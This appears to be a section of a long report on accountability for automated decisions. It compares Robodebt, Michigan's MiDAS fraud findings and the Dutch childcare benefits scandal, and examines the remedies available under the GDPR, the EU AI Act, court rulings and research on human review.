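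About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the A$475 million in compensation, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Those who paid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and others who can show a loss get A$1,000. People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, as can bereaved relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death to which a false debt contributed. Those with the most serious losses will wait longest. The law firm running the scheme expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and start the assessed ones in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

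### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake but called the result fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. One method spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, so somebody who lost her job halfway through could seem to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits. The system sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer used, and could treat a missing reply as proof of fraud. Fraud requires intent, which neither wage records nor an unanswered message can establish. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took wages and tax refunds from people who didn't pay.

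The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. According to its fuller breakdown, the software alone made 40,195 of the findings, and the agency reversed 85% of these. Staff had some part in the other 22,589, and about 44% of those were also wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency refunded US$20.8 million, but it applies the 85% figure to all the findings. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives a 93% error rate for findings made without human review, a figure from an earlier, partial review.

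Claimants could appeal, but some learned of the finding only when the state took their money. They got an answer through the courts. A federal lawsuit led to the wider review and refunds. In a separate case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the state argued that it didn't owe damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. The Michigan Attorney General (2022), whose office had represented the agency, said the money honoured her commitment to fair compensation.

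A judge gave the Michigan settlement final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the case began. About 3,000 people share the money, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). They are a small fraction of those accused, partly because only people whose money the state seized on or after 9 March 2015 qualify (Detroit Free Press, 2023). Someone whose wages the state first took a week earlier might get a refund but no share of the settlement.

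Four claimants also sued the contractors that designed and sold the system, then dropped the case in return for a payment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The settlements do not establish who decided that silence should count as fraud, or whether that person worked for the state or for a contractor.

### The Dutch rule of all or nothing

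In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents later had to prove that they had paid the full cost of the childcare, including their own share. The authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. Suppose a mother receives €9,000 towards childcare that costs €10,000, and can prove that she paid €9,700. A proportionate rule would take back 3% of her benefit, or €270, but the authority would demand the whole €9,000. Parents often faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. If the authority decided that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it could also refuse them an affordable repayment plan.

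Software played a smaller part here than in the other two cases. From 2013, a risk model scored applications and selected some for staff to examine, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. But an anti-fraud team, not the model, singled out about 300 families who used one childcare agency in Eindhoven and stopped their benefits in 2014.

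Dutch parents could appeal to independent judges, and many did. The judges mostly sided with the authority, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. This failure is the hardest to fix by giving people someone to ask, because the parents already had a forum with the power to help them, and it enforced the rule that was ruining them.

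In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised her superiors that it had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. The national ombudsman recommended compensation the same year. The authority followed neither recommendation until journalists and two members of parliament had pressed it for much longer. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, though an election was only two months away and the same prime minister went on to lead the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority.

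The state now accepts the committee's verdict. In its letter to parliament, *Aanbieding Voortgangsrapportage heersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode september* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of Finance repeats the committee's phrase and attributes the injustice to the government's own actions. Palmen, by then the minister of state in charge of compensation, signed the accompanying progress report (Dutch Ministry of Finance, 2026). The report also covers schemes for children, former partners and bereaved relatives, so the state has accepted that it owes something to people about whom it never made a decision.

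About 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and officials had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025. Those they recognised as victims received at least €30,000, and about €40,400 on average. These payments totalled more than €1.7 billion, which suggests roughly 42,000 recognised victims. The share of applicants recognised can't be used as an error rate, because applicants were not a random sample of the parents the authority had pursued. Claims for further losses are still open. By March 2026, 1,069 parents had chosen one of the routes for these claims, and only 130 of them had submitted their list of losses.

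### The three answers compared

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The Australian government | Michigan's unemployment agency | The Dutch government and its tax authority |
| Matter | Debts based on averaged income | Automatic fraud findings and seizures | Full repayment for partial failures of proof, and discriminatory selection |
| Forum that obtained an answer | The Federal Court, then a royal commission | Federal and state courts | Parliament, after pressure from journalists and members |
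| Main consequences | Refunds, settlements of A$112 million and up to A$548.5 million, two corruption findings | Refunds of US$20.8 million and a US$20 million settlement | The government's resignation, a fine, and over €1.7 billion in compensation |

The Dutch scheme came closest to answering each person because an official examined every parent's case, but it took about five years. The American and Australian settlements sort most people into categories. This is faster once the lawyers have agreed, but a claimant learns little about her own file.

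### What the software caused

If clerks had applied Australia's rules by hand, they would have calculated the same false debts. Human Services had used averages before, in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement, and in 2015 it ran a manual version of the new scheme. But clerks could not have reviewed 20,000 people a week, as many as they had previously reviewed in a year. The promised savings depended on taking officers, who used to phone employers, out of the process. Automation therefore explains much of the scheme's scale, but not why the government put the burden of proof on recipients, added a penalty without evidence of wrongdoing, or carried on after the tribunal rulings.

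Michigan's figures allow a rougher comparison. About 44% of fraud findings were wrong when staff had some part in the decision, compared with 85% when they had none, so removing people probably did a lot of damage. However, the agency may have given staff different kinds of cases. An error rate of 44% is also still indefensible, and the staff worked with the same wage records and the same readiness to assume fraud.

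Replacing the Dutch risk model with a lottery would have ended its discrimination by nationality, which was a serious wrong in itself. But a parent picked by lottery who couldn't prove the last €300 would still have owed the full €9,000. The law, the authority's reading of it and the courts' approval determined how much parents had to repay.

### Would a named official have made a difference?

Robodebt already had named people in charge. Government rules made Morrison responsible for the accuracy of what he took to Cabinet. The law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. Human Services was supposed to pass on any decisions that raised important legal questions, but didn't do so until mid-2018. One more duty could easily have been neglected too, and an official determined to protect the scheme might have given claimants false answers,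 as others did to the Ombudsman.

Publicity might have helped more, for example if an official had been required to publish a reply to every tribunal ruling against averaging, saying whether the department would appeal or stop averaging. The official would have had to publish about 29 replies by May 2017, and claimants' lawyers and the press could have read them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier decisions, creating a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, providing a clear route to review automated decisions, and giving a body the power to audit them. None of its 57 recommendations would make a named official answerable for each automated system.

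Michigan is the case where such an official seems most likely to have helped. If 85% of the software's findings were wrong, an average of eight or nine out of ten randomly chosen files would have contained a mistake. Anyone whose job was to explain these findings to the people accused would probably have noticed within days. It is unclear whether the official could then have stopped the system, because the settlements don't establish what the agency's managers knew before 2015 or how they would have reacted.

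Palmen's experience suggests that knowing about a problem is not enough to fix it. She reported the problem in writing but had no power to pay the families. A Dutch official with that power could have accurately told parents in 2015 that the highest court supported the authority. The official could also have read the law more generously, as the Council of State did in 2019, although the law had not changed.

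## Whom the law makes answer to the affected person

The Dutch parents could go to court, but until 2019 the court applied a rule that worked against them. The law a court applies determines what an affected person can demand and from whom. Much of the law written specifically for automated decisions is European, so from here on we assume that the care worker's council is in an EU country.

### What the council owes her

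The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal effects on a person or affect her about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with her makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Even then, she must be able to give her side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

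The council has no contract with the care worker, and consent from someone who needs the money for rent would be doubtful, so the council would need a law that allows it to stop payments automatically. Without one, the stops would be unlawful even if no claimant had ever objected. Article 22 is worded as a right, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case mentioned earlier, the Court of Justice of the European Union read it as a prohibition that nobody has to invoke.

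Britain has loosened its own version of the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most decisions of this kind without meeting any of the three grounds, as long as they tell people about the decision and let them respond, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and the council will say that an officer approved every stop. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does cover decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human signs them. According to Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, the affected person can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The council's scoring system would count as high-risk, since the Act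 lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. One main element of the decision was the income of a second adult in her home, so a proper answer under Article 86 would lead her to the lodger.

Articles 26 and 27 also put duties on the council, but it would owe most of them to a regulator. Under Article 26 it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, which is the only one of these duties that the care worker would notice.

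Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders that score credit, to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The council would have to describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, and how it would handle complaints. To do this honestly, it would have to write that its score could wrongly stop more than a thousand payments. It would send the assessment to the regulator, and claimants could read a summary in a public database.

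### Rights that have been postponed

None of this helps the care worker yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, nine days before Articles 26 and 27 were due to apply. The table shows the dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 26 and 27, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
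| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline Parliament's research service has since updated. The amendment also made Article 27 a little easier to comply with, because an organisation can now reuse parts of the impact assessment it already has to write under the GDPR.

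The amendment didn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, everything not on the list of exceptions applies from 2 August 2026, so the care worker formally has this right already. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027.

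The transitional rule is a bigger obstacle. It exempts the operators of high-risk systems that came into use before December 2027, unless somebody significantly changes the design after that date. That covers every high-risk system in use today, so on a literal reading, Article 86 is in force but nobody can use it yet. A court might prefer a reading that gives the article some effect, since the legislators could have postponed it and didn't.

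Public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they change their systems. A private lender has no such deadline and could keep using an old system outside the Act as long as its design didn't change. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A firm that sells one copy of a scoring model in November 2027 can sell more in 2029 under the same exemption, which gives it a reason not to improve the design.

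Regulators may not be ready either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their national contact points for the Act by the summer of 2026. Three more countries were awaiting a final decision at home.

### When the score is the decision

For now, the care worker has to rely on the GDPR, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it more useful to her than the word "solely" suggests. In that case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, and asked it to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual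 decisions. The provider's helpdesk gave the care worker much the same answer.

The CJEU went through the conditions of Article 22 in turn. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble uses the word broadly and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The CJEU concluded that the word could cover the calculation of a probability. No one disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. To decide whether the score had a serious enough effect, the CJEU relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a score was too low. The score therefore played a determining role, and producing it was itself a decision about OQ.

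The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't have the information. OQ would then have a right to an explanation that nobody could be made to give her. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and closed it by putting the duty on SCHUFA, which had the information.

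Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, noted that whether a score is a decision is less clear than the ruling suggests, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score for the same person to two banks, one of which rejects everyone below a cut-off while the other reads the whole file. Producing the score is then a decision only in the first case, and SCHUFA may not know which bank uses the cut-off.

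In the council's case the evidence is as strong as it could be, because the officer approved all 1,816 flags. The provider's legal role is harder to settle. The GDPR distinguishes a *controller*, which determines why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. SCHUFA was a controller. If the provider only runs the score for the council, the council is the controller and has to answer for both the score and the stop. But the provider chose the household records itself, and a court might decide that this makes it a controller too. The care worker could then demand an explanation from both.

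### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

The CJEU set out what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also shown her a score that suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

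An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that judgment, declined, saying the firm had already told CK enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the judgment. CK went to court again. The judge appointed an expert, who thought the firm should give her the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a year's worth of other people's scores, so she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

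The CJEU agreed that CK had a right to an explanation, but not to everything on that list. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court compared the language versions of that phrase. Some stress that the information should be useful, others that it should be important or easy to understand, and the court concluded that it should be all of these. It also reasoned that the purpose of the explanation is to let people give their side and use their right to contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

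A formula therefore isn't enough, because few people could use it to dispute anything, and a detailed description of every step isn't enough either. The firm has to explain the procedure and principles it *actually applied*, concisely and in plain language, so that CK can tell which of her data it used and how. The court added that a system's complexity is no excuse, and suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

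That suggestion suits the care worker's case well, but it leaves the council a choice that it could abuse. Suppose the score adds 40 points because a record shows a second adult at her address, 15 because her working hours changed and 10 because she returned a form late. That makes 65, and the council's threshold is 60. All of these statements are then true:

- If our records had shown no second adult at your address, we would not have flagged your claim.
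- If your hours had not changed, we would not have flagged your claim.
- If you had returned your form on time, we would not have flagged your claim.

She can learn which fact to correct only from the first. The third is also true, but if the council sent her that one, she might spend the next month apologising for a late form instead of correcting the fact.

Under the same ruling, a firm can't simply refuse to give an explanation because it thinks doing so would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. It must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In the care worker's case, the provider could not refuse to explain its score on the grounds that it was secret, and the council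 could not refuse to discuss the lodger on the grounds that the record was about him. She could be told, without seeing his wages, that somebody thinks he still lives with her.

CK's case also shows that a right may be of little use in practice. She won in 2019, but in February 2025 she was still trying to find out why she couldn't get a €10 phone contract.

### The right to see the record

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, whether or not it has used the data to decide anything, so the care worker may not need to argue about automated decisions. The CJEU pointed out in CK's case that this ordinary right of access, rather than the right to an explanation, lets people check that their data is correct.

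If the organisation got the data from somebody else, it must also pass on whatever it knows about the source, so the council or the provider would have to tell her about the data supplier. She could then demand that the supplier correct its record. The supplier would normally have to notify everyone it had sent the record to, so the correction could spread to other councils that use the same records. The GDPR therefore applies to the one party in the chain that most of the other rules don't cover.

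The right of access has limits. An organisation has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex, but the care worker's rent is due now. National law can also restrict access to protect investigations, and a council would probably try to rely on such a restriction to withhold a fraud score. Even if she got access, she would see what the record contains but would still need the explanation to be sure that it caused the stop.

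### Answering for one's tools

Courts elsewhere have mostly relied on older rules about people who act through others. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he looked up flights on Air Canada's website. The airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to another page, which ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

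In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages. In Australia, Pintarich lost on rather similar facts after relying on a letter that the tax office generated without anyone reading it.

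The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it rests on carelessness and on Moffatt's trust in what the chatbot told him. The care worker never relied on the score, but she could use the same argument if the council's helpline chatbot promised that her payment would restart on Friday and she borrowed money because of it.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier of the tool instead of its user. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and every one of them turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it was neither his employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024 a federal judge in California agreed that it was not an employment agency, but held that it could be the employers' *agent*, which American discrimination laws also cover. By Mobley's account, the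 employers had handed Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. The judge thought that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

The reasoning resembles that in SCHUFA, since both courts looked at who decided in practice. By that test, a firm that only sells spreadsheets is not an agent, because the employer does the sorting. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to people whose applications went through HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. The rulings determined who could take part in the case but did not decide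 whether the software discriminated.

*Mobley* would not help an American care worker, because it concerns hiring and nobody treated her worse for her race, age or disability. It would be more relevant to the man flagged for his foreign surname if a similar law covered benefits and mentioned agents.

California has dealt with the "remarkable submission" by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both the council and the provider, so neither could use that defence against a Californian care worker harmed by the score.

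AB 316 doesn't give her a new claim. She would still have to show that somebody had breached a duty to her, and the defendants keep their other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The foreseeability defence restores part of the excuse that AB 316 removes. The careful council, whose score learned a new pattern the week it flagged her, couldn't plead that the score acted autonomously, but it could plead that nobody could have foreseen what the score would learn. That plea is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap and is open to the same reply.

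### Compensation without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The score the council is already using would fall under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

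Even a new score would rarely be covered, because the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. Purely financial loss is excluded, and so are discrimination and breaches of privacy unless they lead to one of the listed harms. The care worker lost only money, so she has no claim. If she lost her home and developed diagnosed depression, she might have a claim against the provider. She would still have to persuade a court that the score was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the provider would reply that the score met its specification exactly.

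The council would not be liable under the directive, because it only used the product. The data supplier probably wouldn't be liable either, since the directive doesn't treat information as a product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in damages claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The GDPR is again more useful to her. Article 82 provides compensation for financial loss and distress when an organisation breaks the rules, for example by failing to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate. This comes fairly close to strict liability, because once she has shown that a breach caused her loss, the organisation has to prove that it was not in any way responsible. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, each owes her the full amount and can recover a share from the others afterwards. She wouldn't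 have to work out how much of her missing rent was due to the supplier and how much to the council.

### Whom the care worker could reach

The table assumes in each row that she lives where the rule applies.

| Rule | Whom she could reach | What she could get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, right of access | The council, the data supplier, and the provider if it is a controller | The record, its source and a correction | In force |
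| GDPR, Article 22 and the right to an explanation | The council, and the provider if it is a controller | Reasons, a human review and a chance to contest the stop | In force |
| GDPR, Article 82 | All three, if they broke the rules | Money, including for lost rent | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The council | The score's role and the main elements of the decision | In force, but probably unusable for existing systems |
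| AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | The council, mostly through a regulator | Notice that it uses the score | From December 2027, or by August 2030 for its existing score |
| *Moffatt* | The council | Money lost by trusting wrong information | A small-claims ruling that binds nobody else |
| *Mobley* | The provider | Nothing, unless the case were about discrimination in hiring | No ruling on discrimination as of July 2025 |
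| AB 316 | The council and the provider | No claim of its own, but one excuse fewer for them | In force |
| Product Liability Directive | The provider | Money for injury or damaged property, not for lost support | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

The officer is not in the table. These rules generally bind organisations, so the care worker would deal with the council rather than the officer who approved her flag. This suits both the care worker and the officer, because the officer could tell her little.

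A European claimant has more legal options than the two fruitless phone calls suggested. The oldest ones are her best, and she can't yet use the rights that mention AI by name.

### A duty to explain without the evidence

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article on EU law, Piernot objects that the organisation with the duty to explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so. Several firms may each hold part of it. The deploying organisation may log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or threshold that produced a particular result. A supplier can also update its model without the customer keeping track, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

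Suppose the score flags the care worker in March, the provider replaces the model in April, and she asks for an explanation in June. The council has her score and the date, but if nobody kept the old model, nobody can be certain how it would have scored her without the lodger's record. The council would still have a duty to explain, but it could only guess at the record's effect.

In a related objection, Douglas argues that no one can trace how the most complex models reach a result, so engineers explain them with separate methods that only approximate what the models did. These explanations can be wrong and can lead people to trust a decision they ought to challenge. He concludes that the right to an explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to interpret, and that the law should allow only those models to make fully automated decisions. He would also rule out automated decisions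 that depend on predicting how people will behave.

This is a good reason to distrust a chart of what "mattered" to the score, but a weaker objection to the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for CK. The provider can delete the lodger from the care worker's file, run the same model again and see whether it still flags her. This test gives an exact answer however complicated the model is, although it won't show *why* the model gives the record so much weight. Douglas's problem therefore largely becomes Piernot's, because the test requires somebody to have kept the model and her file as they were in March.

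That kind of evidence is missing because nobody arranged to keep it, and contracts can change this. The GDPR already requires a controller's contract with its processor to oblige the processor to help answer people's requests. The AI Act will require providers to give their customers enough information to interpret a system's output. It will also require a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the 2026 amendment added fines for failing to do so. The council could go beyond the legal minimum by refusing to buy a score unless the provider kept old versions and reran contested cases within a week.

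A small council may not have the bargaining power to get such terms, and the terms are useless if nobody enforces them. Courts can help by presuming against a party that doesn't produce evidence it should have. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, and if the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Lord Sales's presumption against public bodies that can't explain their own systems would work similarly. Either rule gives organisations a reason to keep records before anyone complains.

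A presumption would restore the care worker's payment without telling her about the lodger, so the same record could cause trouble again the next year. The AI Act also only requires evidence to be kept for six months, which would have been little use to the people in Michigan who learned of fraud accusations only when the state took their wages, or to Australians whom the government asked about earnings from five years before.

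## Giving the affected person someone to ask: notice, reasons, review and records

Suppose the council improves its process without waiting for a court to order it. The next time the score flags the care worker, her payments continue for a month, and she gets this letter:

> We plan to stop your housing support on 1 March. A record we bought shows a second adult with an income at your address, and his income would reduce what you are entitled to. A computer system picked out your claim. If the record is wrong, please call Dana Ruiz by 28 February. She can keep your support going. Your case number is 4471.

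This would have saved the care worker both of her earlier phone calls. The letter is easy to write, but its usefulness depends mostly on what other parts of the council do.

### An owner, and a letter that arrives

Ruiz must be able to restore a payment and make the provider explain a flag, and she needs enough time to take the call. The council also has to know which systems it uses, or it can't put anyone in charge of them. Large organisations often lack a reliable list. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number doesn't measure how many are missing.

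The care worker also needs to hear about the decision before it takes effect, and to know that software was involved. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a job applicant may never learn that an algorithm screened her out, and so have no reason to ask about it. The council's letter solves this problem only if the care worker opens it. In Robodebt's pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. If the council's claimants replied at the same rate, about 700 of the 1,176 people whose claims were correct would still lose their support at the end of the month. The council should therefore phone or visit people who haven't answered before it stops anything, because a letter alone mainly protects the council by proving that it wrote.

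### Reasons she can use

The letter gives the care worker one fact she can check by looking around her flat. Since January 2026, American health insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse to approve a treatment, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage denials hit six year high*. A reason such as "not medically necessary" would be much harder to dispute than "your records show no X-ray", which a doctor can answer by sending one.

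Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people also need to know why an organisation built and introduced a system, because they may want to challenge that choice as well as the result. The care worker probably doesn't want to read about procurement while her rent is at risk, but a tenants' group might, so the council could publish the longer explanation and keep the letter short.

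Even someone who has been given a clear reason for a decision may need help to dispute it. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) found, in interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, that people's ability to contest a decision depended on the officials they dealt with and on help from third parties. The council could add an advice charity's number to the letter at almost no cost.

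Yurrita Semperena also ran an online experiment on what makes automated decisions seem fair. Explanations and a way to appeal both improved people's views of the process, but she found no evidence that human oversight did. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this result to suggest that the mere presence of a human may not be enough. Her later study found that human intervention had a positive effect, and that people's views of it depended on the decision-maker, the kind of model and the source of the data. The two results are consistent if people care about what the human can do, since a check by an officer who had only two minutes is not very reassuring.

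These experiments measure how fair a process seems, not whether appeals correct mistakes. A council could raise its scores by sending a friendly letter and an appeals form, even if nobody read the completed forms, at least until people started appealing. The results are still a good reason to offer explanations and appeals.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer can act before the decision, like the officer who approves flags, or after a complaint, like Ruiz. Most of the experiments concern the first kind.

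*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers on mistakes made by four commercial face recognition systems. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs of photographs and rated how certain they were that both faces belonged to the same person. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom a system had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of these mistakes, but fewer of those that a system would make even at its strictest settings, which let through very few false matches. They also did better with some systems than with others, although the four were about equally accurate.

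An organisation that buys a more accurate system may therefore have reviewers who catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, though it could still make fewer mistakes overall. The experiment was harder than ordinary work in that Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar faces at each setting. It was easier in that the volunteers had no time limit and didn't know what the system had decided, whereas the council's officer opens a file already marked "high risk".

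Knowing an algorithm's answer changes what people do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's predictions made better predictions themselves, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. More worryingly, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. People who override an algorithm can also bring in their own prejudices. *Man and machine* cites research on sentencing in which a convict's race helped to predict whether the judge would depart from the algorithm's recommendation.

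Other results are more encouraging. In a study of recruiters, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, while the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched without the recommendations scored 0.813, and those who both searched on their own and picked from the recommendations produced the fairest selection. *Man and machine* also describes a group of judges who outperformed an algorithm, apparently by using information it didn't have.

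That last finding suggests that reviewers need a source of evidence other than the machine. Rechecking the household record would only have confirmed the mistake about the care worker, whereas a phone call would have exposed it. It seems worth adding this requirement to the regulator's tests described earlier.

A reviewer can also correct only the decisions that reach her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about public services that send some of a system's outputs to humans and let the rest through. If the council sent an officer only borderline scores, she would never see the care worker's file when the system was confidently wrong about it. *Beyond accuracy* did not test any reviewers, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and theory. The percentages from these experiments are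 not reliable estimates for a benefits office.

### What appeals reveal about everyone else

In the United States, more than 30 million people get Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. Almost all of them need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. Insurers use AI in some of these approval reviews, but the figures they publish on appeals don't separate those reviews from the rest.

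Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. That makes about 380,000 full or partial reversals and about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

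We can't tell from a reversal rate of four in five how many of the denials that weren't appealed were wrong. People with a strong case may be more likely to appeal, in which case the other denials were mostly right. Or the people who didn't appeal may have been too ill, or not have known that they could, in which case their denials may have been wrong just as often.

The table shows how much it leaves open for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The first three columns of figures come from US government reports that KFF summarises in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column assumes that insurers reversed a denial on appeal if and only if the denial was wrong.

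| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of denials that could have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

Of every 100 denials of skilled nursing facility care, patients appealed 18 and won about 17. The number of wrong denials could therefore be anywhere from about 17, if the other 82 were all correct, to about 99, if they were all mistakes. When so few people appeal, we can learn very little from even a 95% success rate about how many denials were wrong.

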